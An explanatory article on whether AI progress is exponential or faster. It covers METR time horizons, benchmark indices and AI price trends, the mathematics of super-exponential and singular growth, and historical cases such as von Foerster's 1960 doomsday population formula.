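# Is AI progress exponential or faster? Growth curves for AI capability, cost and deployment

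## What is exponential growth, and which AI trends are said to follow it?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each unit of time. A savings account that pays 5% a year grows this way, and the yearly interest gets larger because the balance does. People who follow AI apply growth curves to what AI models can do, what it costs to use them, and how widely people and firms have adopted them. They disagree about whether an exponential is the right curve for any of these, partly because the data cover only a short period and capability has no natural unit.

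A constant growth rate implies a constant doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at A0 and doubles every D months has, after t months, the size

A(t) = A0 · 2^(t/D).

Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every six months. It reaches 40 after one year and 640 after three, because six doublings multiply it by 2^6, or 64. If it gained 10 every six months instead, it would reach only 70 after three years. For a falling price, the exponent is negative and D is the halving time. Published figures often give a yearly multiple rather than a doubling time. A quantity that grows m-fold a year doubles every 12/log2(m) months, so fourfold yearly growth means doubling every six months.

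On an ordinary graph the example looks flat at first and then nearly vertical. The apparent moment of take-off is an illusion of the axes and moves to the right if the graph covers more years. A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal heights to equal multiples, so that the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 320 to 640. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log2 A(t) = log2 A0 + t/D,

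which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. Each doubling lifts the line by the same height and takes the same time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the plot bends upward, doublings are coming faster, say after six months, then four, then three. If it bends downward, the growth rate is falling, even where the yearly gains are still getting bigger: a quantity that goes from 100 to 150 to 210 gains 50 and then 60, but its growth rate drops from 50% to 40%.

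The alternatives to exponential growth differ in how the percentage growth rate changes over time. In sub-exponential growth the rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The simplest case is a quantity that gains the same amount every year. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts exponentially, slows at an inflection point halfway up, and levels off at a ceiling. A broken exponential is one exponential followed by another with a different constant rate, which appears on a logarithmic plot as two straight segments with a kink between them. In super-exponential growth the rate keeps rising, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. In its most extreme form, singular growth, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With few data points, a broken exponential that has sped up once is hard to tell apart from a super-exponential, because both bend upward on a logarithmic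 plot and the difference is whether the bending continues.

### Measuring capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses an AI model's capability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

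Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average taken on the logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for some tasks.

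AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and the researchers convert every result to a success or a failure. For each model they fit a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time t:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. That is not far from the real pattern, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. This S-shaped curve shows how success varies with task length, so it isn't evidence about the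 shape of progress over time.

The researchers measure progress over time only in the last step, when they plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found a roughly straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than a result of the method.

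A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, yet on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a colleague who already knows the code would often be quicker.

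Equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Errors in the human times affect the growth trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several such errors and found that they could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

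A task suite can also run out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The same problem is worse for single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They tend to saturate within one to three years, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes, and a test on which every new model scores close to the maximum can no longer show progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method, and the index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It adapts item response theory, a technique from educational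 testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − B))),

where C is the model's capability, B the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model scores 50% where its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can share a scale without having a single test in common. The slope records how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty: a model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on the first, but only about 13 on the second.

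Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 and placing every other model relative to those two. Ratios between scores therefore aren't meaningful. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same data would put it 67% higher if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50. Because the ECI has no meaningful doubling time, analysts plot it on a linear scale and check whether it gains the same number of points each year. In the formula, a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so a straight ECI line is the nearest counterpart to a straight line on the logarithmic plot of time horizons. The index is broader than the time horizon, but, as Nguyen and Fithian observe, its units are harder to interpret.

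### Measuring cost and deployment

Comparing the dollar cost of this year's best model with last year's would mix a change in price with a change in quality. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) holds quality constant by measuring the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set score on a benchmark. This price falls each time a cheaper model reaches the score. Roodman applies the measure to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill.

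*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is equivalent to the price halving nine and a half times in under 18 months, or more than once every two months. The average across Roodman's benchmarks is slower, a 13-fold fall per year.

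The average price customers pay is different from the price of a fixed level of performance. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Fortune (2026) cites data from the spending platform Ramp showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from its March 2026 peak, from $1.15 to 68 cents. This average changes when suppliers cut prices and when customers switch between expensive and cheap models. It can rise even while the price at fixed performance falls, if customers keep moving to the newest model.

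The usual measures of deployment are users, revenue and installed computing power. User counts are the easiest to grasp, but they can't exceed the number of people alive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Revenue reflects how much customers value the service, though price cuts can hold it down while use grows. Computing power is further from any limit. Epoch AI estimates that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of about nine months. However, this estimate covers only new sales, while models run on all the chips installed. Those chips also train new models, so their total power is only a loose guide to how much people use existing ones. The amount of work the chips can do also depends on more than their raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity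 grew 2.6-fold in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

### Steady, accelerating or levelling off

The main evidence for steady exponential growth comes from time horizons. METR compared several curves using data from models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a form of singular growth. It rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing.

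Other sources suggest that the growth rate itself has risen. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* suggests that the doubling time fell to around 3.5 months when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four capability measures. A single speed-up would make the trend a broken exponential, with one steady growth rate followed by a higher one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects more than one speed-up, citing a METR study that estimated recent progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the gain to AI's contribution to AI research.

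A good exponential fit does not rule out an S-curve. The growth rate of a logistic curve equals its starting rate times the share of the ceiling still unused, so the curve grows 99% as fast as a true exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 90% as fast at 10%. Early data are therefore almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Naam (2026) raises a different doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from figures inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the length of these tasks is growing more slowly. METR itself found in an update that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

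The choice of curve matters for planning because differences compound. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold, one that doubles every 3.5 months grows more than 1,200-fold, and one near the ceiling of an S-curve would hardly grow at all. Even a one-year plan can go wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts how a forecaster's median guess in January 2026 was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five.

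## What makes growth faster than exponential, and when does a curve reach infinity?

Twice as many rabbits have twice as many young, which makes their growth exponential. If each rabbit also had more young when there were more rabbits, doubling the population would more than double its speed of increase, and growth would be super-exponential. Economists usually write the dependence of speed on size as a power law,

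dA/dt = k · A^r,

where dA/dt is the speed at which the quantity A increases, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly the speed depends on A. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(r − 1). It falls as A grows if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year. With r = 1/2, quadrupling A only doubles the speed at which it grows, and A grows as the square of time (1, 4, 9, 16). Growth is sub-exponential in both cases. With r = 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/k.

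Under this equation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. Each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before when r = 1/2, and half as long when r = 2.

Suppose that r = 2, that A starts at 1 and that the first doubling takes one year. The solution is

A = 1/(1 − t/2),

with t in years. A reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three quarters. The doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, each using up half of the time that remains before year 2. Infinitely many of them fit into two years, and at t = 2 the formula divides by zero. Since A also equals 2 divided by the number of years left, most of the growth comes at the very end: A is 24 with a month to go, 730 with a day to go and 17,520 with an hour to go.

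This is hyperbolic growth, and every r above 1 produces it. The general solution is

A = A0/(1 − t/t*)^(1/(r − 1)), with t* = 1/((r − 1) · g0),

where A0 is the starting value, g0 the growth rate at the start and t* the date of infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the example g0 is 0.5 per year, which puts the singularity at year 2. With the same start, r = 1.1 would put it at year 20 and r = 1.01 at year 200. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, then showed that the singularity recedes into the future as the exponent approaches 1 but never disappears while the exponent stays above it.

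### Accelerating for ever without reaching infinity

The double exponential 2^(2^t) keeps accelerating but has a finite value at every date. It starts at 2 and reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 after one, two, three and four years. The table compares the exponential 2^t and the hyperbola above with half the double exponential, so that all three curves start at 1 and double in the first year.

| Years | Exponential, 2^t | Double exponential, 2^(2^t)/2 | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/2) |
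|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | – |
| 5 | 32 | 2.1 billion | – |

Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. The first four doublings of the double exponential take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months, and later ones shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to stay finite. The curve completes N doublings in log2(N + 1) years, so a thousand doublings take about 10 years and a million take about 20.

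The power law has no place for such a curve, because it jumps straight from exponential growth at r = 1 to singular growth at any higher r. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of what might happen if AI systems build their own successors, replaces it with the more general equation

dA/dt = f(A),

where f can be any function that stays positive from the starting level upwards. If f fell to zero somewhere, growth would stop there.

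Ord then separates two conditions. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate, rises without bound as A grows. Whether it is also singular depends on how long the whole climb takes. At speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time dA/f(A), and adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity.

The curve reaches infinity at t* if this integral is finite, and never does if the integral diverges. For f(A) = A^2, the growth rate is A, which rises without bound, so the growth is super-exponential. The integral is 1/A0, which is finite, so the growth is also singular.

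If f(A) = A · log A, with natural logarithms, the curve grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time. Its growth rate is log A, which rises without bound, though slowly. The time needed to reach a level A is log(log A) minus a constant, which also rises without bound. A curve that starts at 2.72 takes 2.6 units of time to reach a million and 5.4 to reach 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

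The exact solution is a double exponential. The growth rate of A is the speed at which log A increases. If that speed equals log A, then log A grows exponentially, and A is e raised to an exponential. The curve 2^(2^t) solves the same equation with log A multiplied by 0.69.

Only a narrow range of growth equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Multiplying A · log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which still has no singularity. Squaring the logarithm instead, to get A · (log A)^2, produces one. Moravec found this pattern by solving such equations one at a time, and Ord's integral explains it. Singular growth also need not be hyperbolic, since A · (log A)^2 leads to a curve of the form e^(1/(t* − t)), which eventually outgrows any hyperbola that reaches infinity at the same date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,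 2026) states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. That is true of power-law growth equations but not of growth equations in general.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred a curve that does not reach infinity in finite time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, acknowledges that any power above 1 leads to infinity, but rejects such powers because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Kurzweil used A + A · log A instead. The logarithm represents a network effect, in which each member of a network gains a little as the network grows.

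Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, make the same distinction for the economy. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date, while in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They classify Kurzweil's forecast as Type I.

A quantity's growth can also accelerate because of something outside it. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do all the work of producing goods, and the growth rate of output depends on the level of technology. If technology improves exponentially, independently of output, the growth rate of output also rises exponentially, and output follows a double exponential.

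Another case that is easy to misread comes from Ord. A capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Anyone who knew only the power-law equation might conclude that growth was hyperbolic. But if the rate keeps gaining 10 percentage points a month, then after t months it is 0.1t, and adding up all the growth so far gives

log A = 0.05t^2, or A = e^(0.05t^2).

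That is about a 1,340-fold increase in the first year. The formula treats the percentages as continuously compounded rates; compounding them once a month gives about 310-fold. Either way, A is finite at every date. In Ord's conditions, f(A) is A multiplied by the square root of 0.2 · log A, which grows more slowly than even A · log A. In a hyperbola, by contrast, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls linearly to zero at the singularity. The reciprocals of 10% and 20% are 10 and 5, so a hyperbola through the first two months' figures would reach infinity by the third month.

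Data alone cannot show that a singularity lies ahead, because the integral covers levels that A has not yet reached. A quantity could follow the r = 2 curve through a thousandfold increase and grow only exponentially after that. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, although a growth rate that rises with A is some evidence for it.

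### When each doubling takes 10% less time

Some AI forecasters define super-exponential growth by a rule for doubling times. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, one of the studies behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolated METR's time horizons along several curves. In the super-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes a time T, the total is

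S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + …

If the first doubling takes time T and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then all the doublings after the first take 0.9 times the total time S. So S = T + 0.9S, which gives S = 10T, and infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. Lifland and Jurkovic used a median of 4.5 months for the first doubling, starting in March 2025, which puts the singularity 45 months later, in December 2028.

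The rule is the power-law equation in another form. There, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Setting this factor to 0.9 gives

r = 1 + log2(1/0.9) ≈ 1.15,

and the curve is A = A0/(1 − t/(10T))^6.6. A 10% reduction may sound like a mild correction to an exponential, but any fixed percentage produces a singularity. With 5% it comes after 20T, and with 1% after 100T. To avoid one, the reductions themselves have to fade, as they do in the double exponential, where the second doubling is 41% shorter than the first, the third 29% shorter than the second, and the fourth 22% shorter than the third.

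At first, growth under this rule is hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth. Three doublings take 2.71T instead of 3T, a difference of less than six weeks if T is 4.5 months. The first 22 doublings multiply the quantity by about four million and take 9T. All the remaining doublings fit into the last T, so raising the target a further millionfold delays reaching it by less than one T. The starting level doesn't affect when the quantity reaches infinity. A quantity that began a million times smaller would reach it on the same day if its first doubling also took T.

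A curve with a singularity isn't necessarily higher than one without. After 9T, a double exponential with the same first doubling time would have doubled 511 times, compared with 22 times under the 10% rule. It would stay ahead until a vanishingly short time before 10T, so the curve that never reaches infinity is faster over any range a forecaster could care about. Ord's paper gives an even more extreme case, f(A) = e^A, which produces a singular curve that stays below every hyperbola until the last instant.

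### Where the formula has to fail

A physical quantity, such as the number of chips or the output of an economy, cannot become infinite, so a model in which it does must become inaccurate before that happens. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run economic growth, Roodman (2020) argues that such a model can still be useful, because it fails only once some previously negligible factor becomes important. Delay is one such factor, since an innovation takes time to spread. Any minimum delay limits how many rounds of improvement can happen by a given date, which alone prevents the quantity from reaching infinity. Ord develops this point for AI systems that build their successors.

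The hyperbola with r = 2 shows how good such a model can be before it fails. Suppose that growth has a ceiling of 1,000 and slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already used:

dA/dt = (A^2/2) · (1 − A/1,000).

As on a logistic curve, the ceiling hardly matters at first. The quantity passes 100 a few days before year 2, reaches 900 about six days after it, and then levels off. The hyperbola gives far too high a value for year 2 but nearly the right date for the end of the explosive phase. With a ceiling of 10, growth would slow much less abruptly, and the quantity would take about two years and eight months to reach 9. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is true for a high ceiling, but a low one can end the acceleration well before the singularity.

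An exponential also passes every physical limit eventually, but its formula sets no date by which it must fail. Roodman recounts that the economist Robert Solow joked about the difference between exceeding any bound eventually and doing so "before Christmas". The formula for a singular curve gives the latest date at which the growth can end, but not what will end it or at what level, so a forecaster who uses one needs a view on both.

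Some measures can reach infinity without breaking any physical law. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the *AI 2027* forecast, applies the same reasoning to the time horizon, which has no upper limit if AI systems come to outperform people on tasks of every length. An infinite value then means only that the system has mastered one kind of task, and it may still gain other abilities.

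### A definition that ordinary exponentials satisfy

David Orban, an independent researcher, proposed a different criterion for super-exponential growth. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, starts from a measure of capability, C. Its first derivative, C′, is its speed of improvement, the second, C″, is its acceleration, and the third, C‴, is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban calls a positive third derivative a "jolt", defines super-exponential growth by it, and measures its strength as

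J = C‴/C.

But an ordinary exponential has a positive third derivative. Differentiating C = e^(kt) three times gives k^3 · e^(kt), so J equals k^3, a positive constant. A time horizon that doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, would have k = 1.19 per year and J of about 1.7, and would count as super-exponential although its doubling time never changed. Curves that grow more slowly than an exponential can also meet the criterion. The cube of time, t^3, has a third derivative of 6, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A logistic curve has a positive third derivative until it reaches about 21% of its ceiling, although its growth rate falls from the start.

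Orban concedes part of this, writing that a positive jolt is necessary but not sufficient for doubling times to shrink. The next paragraph nevertheless treats shrinking doubling times as a direct consequence of a positive jolt. Nor is a jolt strictly necessary. For C = 1 + t^2 the third derivative is zero throughout, but the growth rate rises until t = 1. The growth rate is C′/C, and calculus shows that it rises exactly when

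C · C″ > (C′)^2.

Growth is faster than exponential when the curve bends upward on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, where an exponential is a straight line. Testing for this bend requires no derivative higher than the second, which is easier to estimate from noisy data than the third.

Orban also defines a dimensionless version of the jolt, C‴ · C/(C′ · C″), which would have been a better starting point. It equals 1 for every exponential, 1/3 for t^3 and 3 for the hyperbola with r = 2, so comparing it with 1 separates these three curves correctly. Orban tested a method for detecting jolts only on simulated data, because real AI benchmarks lacked suitable long-running data. The method, which also uses the shape and duration of each episode, found 85% to 95% of the simulated jolts, depending on the noise, with false-positive rates of 5% to 15%.

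## Has anything else grown faster than exponentially for long, and how did it end?

The human population is the best-documented case of faster-than-exponential growth. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*, it took all of human history until about 1830 to reach one billion, then doubled in 100 years and doubled again in 40.

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for this acceleration. It came from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist who worked on self-regulating systems, and two co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted the curve

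N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t the date in years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola with r = 2. The population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. By this formula, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out, the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

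The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That date is also von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate against nature, so their growth rate could rise with their numbers. By then, the human population had passed each of the successive ceilings that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others had predicted from logistic curves, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*.

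The table compares the 1960 formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was ahead of the formula. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the formula's failure to around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked long before, at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, when the formula required only 1.7%. By 1980 the formula required 2.1% and the real rate had dropped to about 1.8%. The population was so far ahead that the formula took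 more than a decade to catch up. For 25 years after the growth rate peaked, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the formula still worked.

The faster-than-exponential growth in population ended because people chose to have fewer children, not because of hunger or lack of space. Better medicine, sanitation and food production first cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, so the population surged. Birth rates then fell, and the global rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) stresses that every society that has gone through it has done so exactly once. Part of the growth that kept the formula on track after 1960 was therefore a one-off.

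The world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted doomsday, going by the UN estimate that dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) reported in July. This would not have surprised von Foerster, whose 1960 paper had proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate a system that can regulate itself.

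### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that cooperation makes larger populations grow faster, without explaining how. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). Every person has some chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and for most of history extra food led to more children rather than a higher standard of living.

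If A is the level of technology and N the population, the two links are

growth rate of A = g · N, and N = b · A^c,

where g, b and c are positive constants. By the second equation, N grows c times as fast as A, so its growth rate is c · g · N. Multiplying by N gives

dN/dt = c · g · N^2,

which is the hyperbola with r = 2 again. The acceleration needs both links. With a fixed population, technology would grow only exponentially, and with fixed technology the population would stop at the number the land could feed.

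Kremer found the growth rate roughly proportional to the population over most of the past million years, which fits the model but could have other causes. A separate test compared Eurasia and Africa with the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

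Kremer's model also allows for the acceleration to end. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. New ideas then continue to raise incomes without increasing the population.

### One hyperbola or several exponentials

A single hyperbola fits the distant past less well than the 1960 paper suggested. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then accelerated slightly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year quadrupled relative to that curve, and the population switched to a much steeper hyperbola that would have reached infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the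 switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, found a similar result with 206 data points and a more sensitive test. They plotted the reciprocal of the growth rate, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. It did so for about 290 years of the industrial era, then began to rise about 60 years ago. Growth was also very uneven over their longer record, with almost none for over 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire and another interruption during the Black Death.

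The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) explained two million years of economic output by combining three exponentials, without a hyperbola. World output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once farming dominated, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The acceleration comes from the changes between modes, and over a long enough period a few such jumps look like a smooth hyperbola.

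The two readings differ most in their forecasts. In the hyperbolic reading, growth keeps accelerating without any new invention on the scale of farming, while in Hanson's it stays exponential until another mode begins. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so Hanson suggested that a new mode within a century might double output in days rather than years. But that extrapolation is based on only two transitions. Hanson's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because it implies growth of nearly 12% a year. Hanson held that the economy was still moving towards that rate, but world output has since grown by only about 3% a year.

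Better statistical analysis of the same data probably can't settle the matter. Most population figures for the years before 1500 are rough reconstructions, and Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that they are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated steadily between the rise of farming and the modern era. Modern data partly support both views. The jump around 1700 looks like a change of mode, but growth then kept accelerating for more than two centuries, whereas a single industrial exponential would have had a constant growth rate. Hanson's model can fit this only as a very slow transition.

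Even where a hyperbola fits, the date of its singularity is uncertain. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette used data up to 2000 to predict a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko notes that the same data allowed a singularity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 if the exponent in the formula was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. Predicting a peak instead of a singularity has not worked well so far either. Yakovenko predicted that world population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN estimate is already higher, although Yakovenko's fit uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

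### World output after 1970

Economic output accelerated even more than population, because both the number of people and output per person rose. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world output between the years 1 and 1973 with a quadratic hyperbola, which divides a constant by the square of the number of years left. This corresponds to r = 1.5 in the power-law equation.

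Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* added randomness. One plague or war can push the data off a deterministic model's curve, and it is hard to judge how serious the mismatch is. Roodman's equation still contains a power of output, but adds a random shock at every moment, so it produces a range of possible histories with a probability for each. Fitted to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, it gave r of about 1.55 and a median date of 2047 for the explosion.

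Because each shock is independent of the one before, the model treats the slowdown since about 1970 as a run of bad luck. It projects that growth will return at once to the rate implied by the size of the economy. The power-law formula for the date of the singularity gives a rough idea of how much this assumption matters. With r = 1.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, the economy should have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Starting from 3% instead, the same formula would put the singularity around 2080.

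The fall in birth rates is a lasting cause of the slowdown, so even that date is too early. The world economy still produces more every year, but the extra output no longer speeds up growth in the number of people who could have ideas. Roodman read the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over long periods and might either take off or collapse, not as a literal forecast for 2047. A new growth explosion would need something to replace the missing people, and he considered AI the most likely candidate.

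### Computers, storage and communication

Information technology has gone through far more doublings than population, in much less time. In the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s and every year by 2000. Kurzweil called this a double exponential and attributed it to a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of technology to build the next and success attracts more money.

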